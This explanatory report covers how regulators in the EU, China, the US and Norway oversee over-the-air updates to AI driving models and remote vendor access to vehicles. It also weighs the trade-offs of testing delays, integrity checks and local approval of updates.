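An update that needs a skilled step, such as recalibrating a sensor, can go ahead only with a qualified person present or in control. This would apply to a perception model that needs new camera calibration in a workshop.

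The regulation also introduced a software identification number, the RXSWIN. GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R156* defines it as an identifier, chosen by the carmaker, for the software relevant to approval under a particular UN regulation. The X stands for that regulation's number, so steering software covered by Regulation 79 has an R79SWIN. An inspector can read the number through the car's diagnostic port.

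In the original version, the carmaker had to change the number only if an update led to an extended or new approval. Two cars with the same number could therefore run different driving models if the carmaker had judged that the difference did not affect approval. After a crash, an investigator would also need the hash of the deployed artefact.

Regulation 156 originally let carmakers declare their software versions to the authority instead of using a software identification number. A revised version, the 01 series of amendments, makes the number mandatory. Since June 4, 2026, this version has bound the countries that apply the regulation, according to the United Nations' *Amendements au Règlement de l'ONU n° 156* (2026). Its details are still unsettled, and one proposed interpretation would exempt systems that the carmaker doesn't plan to update.

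### Does a retrained model need a new approval?

Suppose the carmaker retrains version 8 of its perception model to recognise a new kind of scooter. Automatic emergency braking, which UN Regulation 152 covers, uses the same model. Regulation 156 requires the carmaker to consider whether entries in the approval documents must change, whether the earlier test results still cover the car, and whether any change to the car's functions affects the approval.

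The documents are the easy part. If they name the software version or describe what the network detects, the carmaker has to amend them.

It is harder to decide whether the approval test results still apply after the model is retrained. Version 7 braked for a dummy cyclist in front of an authority's engineers. On a strict reading, every retraining requires new tests, because it may have changed any of the model's behaviour. On a lenient reading, the old results still apply because emergency braking is the same function with the same purpose. A carmaker could also repeat the approval tests privately with version 8 and argue that a pass keeps the old results valid. This seems sensible, though a handful of tests provides little evidence of how the network behaves in other situations.

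If an update enables a car to recognise scooters and brake for them, the carmaker has altered an approved function, even if everyone would welcome the change.

| Update | Does it affect the approval? |
|---|---|
| New colours on the display, same weights | Almost certainly not |
| Retrained model, same results in private braking tests | Arguable |
| Retrained model that brakes noticeably later in those tests | Probably yes |
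| New hands-free driving function | Yes |

The carmaker makes this judgement first. If it decides that the update does not affect any approval, it records its reasons and can release version 8 without outside review, though the authority may inspect the records later. If it decides that the update does affect an approval, it must notify the authority, which can accept the change under the existing approval or demand further tests.

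A carmaker could follow either route and still not discover that version 8 misses cyclists in heavy rain. Regulation 152's braking tests take place on a dry road, so the carmaker could repeat them all honestly, pass, and release the software with the fault.

Regulators know that the boundary is vague. GlobalAutoRegs reports that the UN group on cybersecurity and updates may develop a classification of updates. GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for amendments to UN Regulations* (2026) describes a plan to amend 13 regulations, including those on emergency braking and driver assistance. Carmakers would have to tell the testing body which hardware and software influence performance, and the test report would include this information. This would at least tie each result to a software version. A working party discussed the plan in September 2026.

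Regulators have not settled whether one authority must judge the whole case. A carmaker can get its management certificate in one country and its type approval in another. According to GlobalAutoRegs, Germany reported problems with one such arrangement in 2026 and proposed requiring the same authority for both. The United Kingdom objected that this would have large consequences for carmakers that work with several authorities.

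### What the voluntary standards add

The UN regulations state what a carmaker must achieve but leave most of the method open. For the method, engineers usually turn to standards from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO). *Cyber Security and Software Updating*, guidance from the UK's Vehicle Certification Agency, states that Regulation 155 maps closely to ISO/SAE 21434 and that ISO 24089 is the nearest equivalent to Regulation 156.

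ISO/SAE 21434, published in 2021, sets out how to analyse threats, derive security requirements and handle vulnerabilities throughout a car's life. ISO 24089, from 2023, covers software updates, from planning a release and assembling the package to dealing with failures in the field. Neither standard is law. Regulation 155 mentions ISO/SAE 21434 only in a footnote, as an example of what an authority's staff should know. The UN guidance on Regulation 156 refers to ISO 24089, but GlobalAutoRegs describes it as non-mandatory guidance. But a carmaker that follows the standards has a much easier audit, and it can bind its suppliers to them by contract.

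ISO/PAS 8800, published in December 2024, deals specifically with AI. It extends the older standards ISO 26262, which covers faults in electronics and software, and ISO 21448, which covers hazards that arise even when nothing has broken, such as when the sun blinds a camera. It covers safety requirements for a neural network, the choice and upkeep of training data, testing, the tools used to build the model, and monitoring after release. It also calls for an assurance argument, a reasoned case that the evidence supports the claim of safety.

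ISO/PAS 8800 addresses the problem with version 8 more directly than either UN regulation. A carmaker that followed it properly would have to define the weather in which the model must detect cyclists, then justify its training and test data against that definition. This should reveal a lack of rainy scenes. But the document doesn't set a maximum error rate or a limit on negative flips, and no authority has to check whether a carmaker has followed it. PAS stands for publicly available specification, which ISO uses when a subject is not yet ready for a full standard.

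### How the EU AI Act reaches cars

The EU's AI Act of 2024 imposes strict duties on high-risk AI, but Article 2 exempts AI in products covered by certain older laws, including those on vehicle approval, from nearly all of these duties. The EU leaves the regulation of AI that steers or brakes a car to its vehicle rules.

A short addition to *Regulation (EU) 2019/2144* (2019), the European Union's vehicle safety law, links the two. When the European Commission writes detailed rules for automated vehicles that involve AI safety components, it must take into account the AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems. Those requirements cover data quality, record-keeping, human oversight, accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. This duty is weaker than a duty to apply the requirements, and it falls on the Commission, not the carmaker, so the AI Act doesn't by itself oblige anyone to examine version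 8.

A voice assistant with no safety role falls outside this exemption, so the Act's ordinary rules apply to it, such as the duty to inform people that they are dealing with an AI system.

### The UN regulation on automated driving

Most of the rules above concern security and process, but UNECE's newest regulation covers how well a car drives when no human is in charge. UNECE's vehicle forum approved two versions on June 24, 2026: a UN regulation for countries that use type approval, and a global technical regulation that countries such as the United States and China can adopt through their own rulemaking, as Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) explains.

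The rules require an audited safety management system, credible test environments and continuous monitoring on the road. The carmaker must show that the system poses no unreasonable risk and drives at least as well as a competent human, according to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026). The global version combines simulation, track tests and real-world tests in a documented safety case, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026). This approach resembles Waymo's internal process more than a traditional braking test, except that somebody outside the company sees the evidence.

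The type-approval version was not yet in force in early December 2026. UN News expected it to take effect about a month after the vote, but a notice from the United Nations (2026) gives a later date. The draft, provisionally numbered 185, counts as adopted unless more than a fifth of the countries in the agreement object within six months of July 30, 2026. It would then take effect at the end of January 2027, the month also given in The Straits Times' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars, says UN* (2026).

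Cars that assist a driver are already subject to Regulation 171. Their makers must demonstrate a safety management system to the authority every three years and report annually on how the assistance performs. Annual reports would eventually reveal a bad AI model, but with releases every six months, the carmaker might have replaced it by then.

### China: file first, then update

China's mandatory national standards for vehicle cybersecurity (GB 44495) and software updates (GB 44496) have applied to new vehicle types since January 1, 2026. They cover mostly the same topics as the two UN regulations, including management systems, protection of update packages and information for users, but GB 44495 is more specific about testing. For example, testers try to install a tampered update and check that the car rejects it. This is a useful test of the signature system, but it would not detect a faulty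 model that the carmaker had signed.

China's industry ministry and market regulator went further than the UN rules in a notice issued on February 28, 2025, which requires carmakers to file each OTA update with the authorities before release. If an update changes technical parameters on which the car's approval depends, the carmaker must also get the approval amended. Updates that add or alter automated driving, in which the car drives without constant supervision, need the ministry's permission. The notice also forbids carmakers from using updates to hide defects that should lead to a recall.

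Officials tightened their position after a fatal crash of a Xiaomi car in March 2025, shortly after its driver-assistance system had been in control. In April the ministry held a meeting for carmakers that nearly 60 representatives attended. According to press accounts, the ministry told them to test assistance functions thoroughly, stop using customers to test unfinished versions, and release updates less often. This is administrative pressure, and the accounts give no fixed limit on releases per year.

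Fewer releases would give each version more time to accumulate miles. The restriction on customer testing makes a staged release harder, though a carmaker can still start with employees or use shadow mode.

China is also preparing a mandatory standard for automated driving, which Xinhua's *China co-develops first global technical regulation for automated driving systems* (2026) describes as more detailed than the global regulation. 王 (2026) reports in *Erste globale Automatisierte-Fahrregelung verabschiedet* that drafting was complete by June 2026 and the standard was awaiting approval.

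### The United States: certify first, recall later

Companies that sell cars in the United States certify that their cars meet federal safety standards. NHTSA does not approve vehicles before sale, and the standards contain no general test for a driving network. Some states, including California, require a permit to operate driverless cars, but this permit is not an approval of each new model.

The main control is the recall. A manufacturer that decides a vehicle has a safety defect must report it to NHTSA within five working days, notify owners, and provide a free remedy. These duties also apply when the remedy is an over-the-air update. NHTSA made this point to Tesla in an October 2021 letter, after the company, without filing a recall, sent out an update that improved the detection of emergency vehicles' lights. An update that only improves a model needs no report. The carmaker is the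 first to judge whether a retrained model is a repair or an improvement, and it has an incentive to call it an improvement to avoid a recall.

Remote updates can make recalls more effective, because many owners never take their car in. *Opportunities to Improve Repair Rates for Recalled Vehicles* (2024), a report by the US Congress's audit office (GAO), identifies five main factors that affect whether owners respond and notes that over-the-air technology can change them. In January 2025, NHTSA proposed requiring electronic recall notices as well as first-class mail.

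DoNews' *NHTSA拟推OTA远程召回改革以提升维修完成率* (2026) reports that NHTSA announced further plans in November 2026 and that the agency's head, Jonathan Morrison, made remote recalls a priority at a summit. The plans include better notices, a tool for checking many cars at once, and $1.5 million in grants to help states add recall information to vehicle registration notices. Remote recalls would still have to meet the same standards as other recalls. None of the reported measures would require a check before an update. DoNews labels the item as machine-written and dates the summit to November 8, a Sunday, so the details are weak evidence until NHTSA's own documents confirm them.

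A Commerce Department rule published in January 2025 applies before sale, but it concerns who wrote the software. It bans the import and sale of passenger cars whose connectivity or automated driving software comes from companies under Chinese or Russian ownership, control or jurisdiction. The software ban starts with model year 2027, and a ban on connectivity hardware follows with model year 2030. Carmakers and importers must submit declarations that they comply.

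The rule allows software that existed before March 17, 2026, to stay in use, provided that no company covered by the ban maintains or alters it after that date. A carmaker can therefore keep an old Chinese driving model but can't accept a retrained version from the same supplier, even if the new version fixes a dangerous fault. A company not covered by the ban would have to do the work. The ban on driving software covers only systems that can do all of the driving, at least in some conditions, so software that merely assists a driver is not banned unless it also runs the car's radio link.

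Such a rule may reduce the chance that a hostile state plants a backdoor through a supplier, but it does not protect against a careless American supplier or poisoned images in a widely used dataset.

### Must anyone outside the company examine a new model?

| | Before the first sale | Before a new model reaches cars already sold |
|---|---|---|
| European Union | An authority approves the vehicle type | Only if the update affects an approval, which the carmaker judges first |
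| China | An authority approves the vehicle | The carmaker always files the update; some changes need approval |
| United States | The carmaker certifies the vehicle itself | No |

In the European Union and the United States, a carmaker can usually release an ordinary retraining of a driver-assistance model without notifying an authority or having independent engineers test the new weights. In China, the carmaker must first file the update with an authority, but filing does not mean that independent engineers test the weights.

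The difference matters most when the carmaker doesn't know its model has a fault. If version 8 misses cyclists in heavy rain, an unaware carmaker can truthfully record in Europe that the model passed its tests, file the same results in China, and release it in the United States without telling anyone. In all three places, the authorities have strong powers once cyclists are being hurt.

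## Which safeguards work against each other?

If version 8 of a car's software is hurting cyclists, the carmaker has to decide how long to test a repaired version 9 before releasing it. Longer testing can catch more faults in version 9, but it also leaves cyclists exposed to version 8 for longer.

Engineers have found ways around some conflicts between safeguards. In tests, a trusted execution environment (TEE) that could use the accelerator slowed most models by only a few percent. A signed permission lets a carmaker revert to an old version without exposing the car to rollback attacks. Other conflicts remain because the safeguards involved protect against different dangers.

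### What two weeks of testing cost

Suppose version 8's fault causes one serious event per 10 million kilometres, and a million cars each drive 40 kilometres a day. Together they cover 40 million kilometres a day, so the fault causes four serious events daily. If the carmaker tests version 9 for another 14 days, the fault causes 56 more serious events in the meantime.

The case for testing is that version 9 may be worse. Suppose it has a new fault like the one in the staged-release example, with one event per million kilometres and so 200 events in a million cars during the five days before the carmaker stops it. Two weeks of testing would then be worthwhile if it had more than a 28 percent chance of catching the fault. In general, testing for $t$ more days is worthwhile if

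$$pH > f \lambda N d\, t$$

Here $p$ is the chance that the tests reveal a fault that would otherwise have reached the cars, and $H$ is the number of events that fault would have caused. On the other side, $\lambda$ is the known fault's rate per kilometre, $N$ the number of cars, $d$ the distance each drives in a day, and $f$ the share of the known fault's events that the new version prevents. The formula leaves out the time needed to repair any faults the tests find.

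The example assumes that version 9 fixes the old fault completely, so $f$ is 1, but a carmaker can't count on that. International Business Times' *Waymo's Driverless Cars Have a School Bus Problem* (2026) reports that US regulators are investigating whether Waymo's school-bus fix worked at all. If version 9 prevented only half of the events, the delay would lead to 28 extra events instead of 56, and a 14 percent chance of catching the new fault would justify it.

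The answer depends even more on $H$. If a subtle fault went unrecognised for 60 days, it would cause 2,400 events, and a 2.3 percent chance would then be enough.

The carmaker can also decide each day whether to keep testing. Early tests usually find the most faults, so $p$ falls from day to day, while each day still adds four events. With $H$ at 200, another day of testing is worthwhile only if it has more than a 2 percent chance of revealing the fault.

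Temporarily restricting a driving function can often reduce the harm that occurs while an update is being tested. If switching off one function in heavy rain prevented nine in ten of the events, about six would still occur during two weeks of testing. This doesn't work for a function such as emergency braking, which presumably prevents far more crashes than it causes.

When a flaw is under active attack, the rate of serious events rises because attackers copy a method that works. If attacks start at four serious events a day and double every three days, waiting two weeks would allow about 375 events, more than half of them in the last three days. A bad version 9 would cause only 200, so waiting the full two weeks would do more harm than good even if the tests were certain to find the fault.

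Releasing a fix can also help attackers, who can compare the old and new software to find the flaw. A slow staged release then leaves cars still waiting for the update in more danger than before. The carmaker's best option is usually a narrow fix that needs little testing, preferably one made on its own servers. The two carmakers whose login systems Shah and Curry broke into closed the hole in about two hours, without waiting for cars to install an update.

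Carmakers' records could settle much of this if they show how often past releases introduced a serious fault, on which day of testing engineers caught each one, and how long the faults that testing missed went unrecognised. Carmakers seldom publish these figures.

### Locked computers and crash investigations

The encryption that stops a rival from copying a driving model can also stop an investigator from reading what the car recorded before a crash. Kühnapfel and colleagues, the Berlin researchers who broke into Tesla's computers, used this to justify their work. They write that outsiders with access can look for privacy violations, reconstruct crashes, and search for weaknesses, including inputs that fool the model. Rumours of hidden features were another reason for their work.

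A lawsuit over a fatal crash shows how much such access can matter. A Tesla Model S using Autopilot, the company's driver-assistance system, had hit a parked truck, killing one person and injuring another. Tesla said it could not find the crash data. According to FlowingData (2025), which quotes the Washington Post, the plaintiffs' lawyers took a copy of the data on the Autopilot computer to a hacker known as greentheonly. Within minutes he found the crash data, marked for deletion, and confirmation that Tesla had received it. PC Gamer's *Tesla claimed to have lost key evidence in wrongful death suit* adds that Tesla had suggested switching on the damaged computer to see what data remained, which the hacker thought was likely to destroy evidence. The case led to a $243 million ruling against Tesla.

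Data copied from a recent Tesla would be harder to read than data from an older one. Kühnapfel and colleagues, whom greentheonly helped with hardware, list the storage in Tesla's earlier driving computers as unencrypted and in its later ones as encrypted, so a copy from a later computer would be unreadable without the key.

Carmakers have good reasons for the locks, which protect people's privacy as well as the model. Access gained for one purpose also tends to be useful for others. According to the CCC programme, the Berlin team's earlier break-in to Tesla's infotainment computer temporarily let them activate functions that customers normally pay for.

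A carmaker can also argue that crash investigators don't need to break into a car's systems, because authorities can demand the data. The investigators' findings sometimes favour the company. The Star's *US Fed probe suggests Tesla's self-driving feature wasn't to blame in crash* (2026) reports that federal investigators found the driver had pressed the accelerator to full speed in a Tesla crash that killed a woman in her home. That finding is more convincing from federal investigators than from Tesla.

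But the information a regulator obtains may stay secret. *Tesla Cybercab FMVSS Certification* (NHTSA, 2026) records an inquiry, opened on September 3, into the technical data behind Tesla's claim that its Cybercab, which has no permanent steering wheel or pedals, meets federal safety standards. *Tesla Swears Cybercab Meets Federal Safety Standards* (Rivers, 2026) reports that Tesla answered the agency's 21 questions, but that the public version of its answers contains no information. *Tesla confirms Autopilot/FSD was 'engaged' when car crossed a median* (Lambert, 2026) describes a fatal crash for which Tesla confirmed that driver assistance was on but redacted other details. The regulator can still act on what it has read, but independent experts can't check its conclusions.

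Much of this conflict would disappear if carmakers protected the recordings, which investigators need, separately from the weights, which rivals want. A carmaker could encrypt crash recordings with a separate key and split that key so that any two of the owner, a court and the carmaker could open them. The event data recorder, which stores figures such as speed and braking for the seconds before a crash, is a precedent. US rules require a carmaker that fits one to ensure that a tool for reading it is on sale. But the recorder doesn't store what the driving model detected, which investigators increasingly need to know.

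An authority could accredit researchers as examiners to test the model itself. In a supervised laboratory, they would send images to the model and see its outputs, but not its weights. They would have to keep trade secrets but could publish the faults they found. The laboratory would have to limit the number of images they send, because someone can train a copy of a model on its outputs. No such scheme seems to exist for driving models. A trial with one carmaker would show whether examiners find faults that the company missed, and whether anything leaks.

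### When a check fails at 100 km/h

Suppose a car is on a motorway when its driving computer, which checks its weights once a second, finds that the hash no longer matches. The mismatch shows that something has changed, but not how much it matters. One bit may have flipped by chance, with hardly any effect on the car's path, or an attacker may have altered the model to make the car swerve.

The argument for shutting down an altered model is that nobody has tested it, so none of the evidence that the model is safe still applies. But a car with no model is dangerous immediately, which is a reason to keep the altered one running. For example, a car might have 0.85 metres between it and the lane line on each side as it enters a bend with a radius of 500 metres. If it continued straight ahead at 100 km/h, it would start to cross the line after about one second, before most drivers could take over.

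Stopping is also dangerous. *Tesla's driver assist faces new pressure after two fatal crashes* (Popa, 2026) describes two fatal US crashes in which Teslas were standing still in live traffic lanes with driver assistance engaged. Tesla redacted the reasons, so outsiders can't tell whether the cars stopped because of a failed check, a falsely detected obstacle or something else.

Designers therefore plan for a minimal-risk manoeuvre, which stops the car as safely as the situation allows, for example on the hard shoulder instead of in the lane. UN Regulation 157, on automated lane keeping, aims to limit braking during this manoeuvre to 4 metres per second squared. At that rate, a car travelling at 100 km/h takes seven seconds and 96 metres to stop, and it must be steered throughout.

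| Response to a failed check | What it needs | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Reload the damaged weights | A clean copy in storage, and a hash for each block | An attacker may damage them again |
| Switch to a fallback system | A second computer with its own model | Both may have the same flaw |
| Hand over to the driver | A driver who is ready | Takes several seconds, and a driverless car has nobody to take over |
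| Minimal-risk manoeuvre | Working sensors, steering and brakes, and a simple planner | The car may have to stop in traffic |

Reloading could fix most accidental errors. If the car has a signed hash for each one-megabyte block, it can find the damaged block and replace only that. Reading one megabyte takes half a millisecond at 2 gigabytes a second, so the model might not miss a trajectory. If the same block fails again, the car should treat it as an attack.

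The fallback system can be much simpler than the main model because it only has to keep the car in its lane and avoid obstacles until the car stops. It can also support a degraded mode, in which the car slows down, leaves a larger gap to the vehicle ahead and makes no lane changes until it reaches an exit. A second copy of the main model protects against a memory error in the first, but an attacker who exploited a flaw in their shared software could alter both.

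A rule that stops a car after every failed check would stop some cars unnecessarily. A million cars that each drive for an hour a day and run one check per second would run 3.6 billion checks daily. If one check in a billion fails because of a harmless flipped bit, three or four cars a day would stop without need, some of them in fast traffic.

Attackers could exploit such a rule. Making a model misbehave in a way that helps them is hard, but damaging one bit is much easier and, under a strict rule, enough to stop the car. Someone who could do this to many cars at once could block a city's main roads. A moving car should therefore react only to checks on its own hardware. Anyone with a radio jammer can block replies from the carmaker's server or prevent the car from renewing its update metadata before it expires, so the car should deal with missing replies and expired metadata after it has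 parked. An attacker might also trigger harmless alarms for weeks, wait for the carmaker to relax the rule, and then make a harmful change.

To choose a rule, a carmaker needs to know how many of its alarms are harmless. It also needs to compare the risk of an emergency stop with the risk of driving slowly on the fallback system for a few minutes. There seem to be no public figures for either.

### One company with access to every vehicle

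A carmaker that can repair a million cars overnight with a software update can also use one to disable them, and so can a criminal who takes over its servers or a government that can give the company orders. The US ban on Chinese and Russian driving software addresses part of this danger, but American carmakers still have the same power over their own cars.

Ruter, which runs public transport in and around Oslo, investigated this danger in the summer of 2025 by taking two buses into a mountain, where no outside signals could reach them. One was a new bus from the Chinese maker Yutong, and the other was a three-year-old bus from the Dutch maker VDL. Ruter's *We have conducted a comprehensive safety test of electric buses* reports that only the Yutong bus could receive over-the-air updates. Yutong could also access the bus's battery and power supply control system through a Romanian SIM card.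 Ruter concluded that Yutong could in theory stop the bus or make it unusable. The cameras were not connected to the internet. The test also found flaws in a Chinese update platform that Yutong uses, and the platform's provider has since fixed them.

Ruter did not report that anyone had stopped a bus remotely. Fortune's *Tests showing Chinese-made buses can be stopped remotely prompt Norwegian pullback* (2025) also quotes Ruter as saying that nobody can drive the buses remotely. Movia, a Danish transport company, said the findings showed that neither a hacker nor the supplier could take control of a bus. It also said the Norwegian advisers did not consider this a specifically Chinese problem.

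Yutong called remote control "technically impossible". According to Sustainable Bus' *Yutong responds to cybersecurity allegations*, the company said that the telematics unit has no physical connection to the steering, propulsion or brakes. It also said that it installs updates only with the operator's approval, and that these updates affect only comfort, display and diagnostic functions.

Ruter and Yutong disagree about whether Yutong could remotely cut a bus's power. Ruter never claimed that Yutong could steer one. A bus can't move with its battery switched off, whether or not its telematics unit is connected to the motor. Neither side has published a test that would settle the question by sending a shutdown command through Yutong's own channel to a parked bus and checking whether it still starts.

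Australian researchers tried something similar on a pickup truck from another Chinese maker, BYD. Fortify Labs' *BYD Shark 6* (2026) explains that they set out to simulate a maker's remote access and demonstrate how someone could abuse it. The researchers owned the truck and did not try to break in from outside, so the work is evidence about what a maker could do but not about how easily a stranger could gain the same access. BYD replied that the "hacker" had tapped into the truck's wiring, according to Carscoops' *BYD Says 'Hacker' Tapped Into Shark 6 Wiring* (2026).

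### What governments concluded about the buses

In August 2026, Norway's transport ministry (Samferdselsdepartementet) published a risk assessment, *Forslag til endring i forskrift om utslippskrav til kjøretøy ved offentlig anskaffelse*. The ministry finds the same weaknesses in modern buses generally, whatever their country of origin or fuel. It considers a direct Chinese cyberattack on Chinese vehicle brands unlikely, and worries more that one attack on a dominant supplier could disable much of the fleet. It expects that by 2033, without new measures, about 60 percent of Norway's buses will come from countries with which Norway has no security cooperation. It proposes that buyers use several makers and countries, and that they be allowed to depart from the zero-emission rule for city buses when security requires it.

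Using several bus makers limits how many buses attackers can stop at once, which matters most if Norway needs buses to evacuate a city. However, it doesn't make an attack less likely, and may give attackers more ways in.

Evidence from two other governments is more reassuring but rests less on testing. In Denmark, the consultancy EY found no documented reason to treat Chinese buses as a greater risk, according to EconoTimes' *Yutong Overseas Bus Sales Rise 22.49% as Buyers Review Security*. EY relied on questionnaires and documents and did not test a bus. Movia had estimated that buying European electric buses instead would cost an extra 13 to 26 million kroner a year. In the United Kingdom, the transport secretary told Parliament that the risk was under control, as summarised in Beyond the Vote's *Letter from the Secretary of State for Transport relating to connected buses* (2026). England's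 Yutong buses, of which there are about 600, get their updates in workshops, not wirelessly. The British dealer, Pelican, controls these updates, according to routeone's *Yutong and Pelican respond to electric vehicle cybersecurity reports* (2025).

### Local approval and its price

The British arrangement is a form of local approval, in which a vehicle accepts an update only after someone other than its maker approves it. It suits 600 buses that already visit a depot. For a million private cars, the second party would have to send its own digital signature by radio, and each car would check both that signature and the maker's.

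Ruter chose a version of this for its buses. The Yutong bus has only one route between the outside world and its critical functions, so Ruter can isolate the bus or delay incoming signals to inspect them. More integrated vehicles will be harder to protect this way. Breivik and Tjomsland (2026), in *ITS Norway mener*, warn that removing the SIM card is not a simple solution either. Ruter did not test it, and a vehicle can also receive signals through Wi-Fi, Bluetooth, satellite or a hidden electronic SIM.

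Breivik and Tjomsland acknowledge that operators want over-the-air updates because they fix faults quickly without a trip to the workshop. They object that the maker encrypts the updates and controls the whole process, so the operator no longer knows what its own vehicles can do. An approver who can't read an update could still install it on one isolated bus and watch what happens. That would catch a crude fault, but not a backdoor with an unusual trigger.

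It is also unclear who would do this work. Kollektivtrafikkforeningen (2025), Norway's public transport association, considers it demanding for 15 transport companies to each assess security risks. A national body would have more expertise, but it would become another target for attackers and could add delay.

Each day that local review delays a fix for the fault in version 8 leads to four serious events per million cars, or 28 in a week. An emergency procedure could let the carmaker switch off a dangerous function without waiting for approval. But the carmaker, or an intruder on its servers, could use the same procedure to disable the fleet.

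A possible compromise is to limit how many cars the carmaker can change each day without local approval. With a limit of 5 percent, misuse could affect at most 50,000 cars on the first day, which would give others time to notice and block further changes. A genuine fix would take 20 days to reach every car, and the old fault would cause about 38 events while cars waited. Whether the limit is worthwhile depends on how likely misuse is, and nobody has a reliable figure for that.

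Approving updates is also not enough if the maker can send commands to the vehicle, because a command that cuts the power needs no new software. The vehicle or a local firewall would have to reject any remote command that could stop the vehicle in traffic.

Norway has ordered a study that may show how practical such measures are. Samferdselsdepartementet's *Supplerende tildelingsbrev nr. 10 oppdrag nr.18* (2026) instructs the national road administration to examine the data buses send and receive, assess whether the buses can run for long periods without a network connection, and carry out physical tests if useful. The results are due by February 1, 2027.
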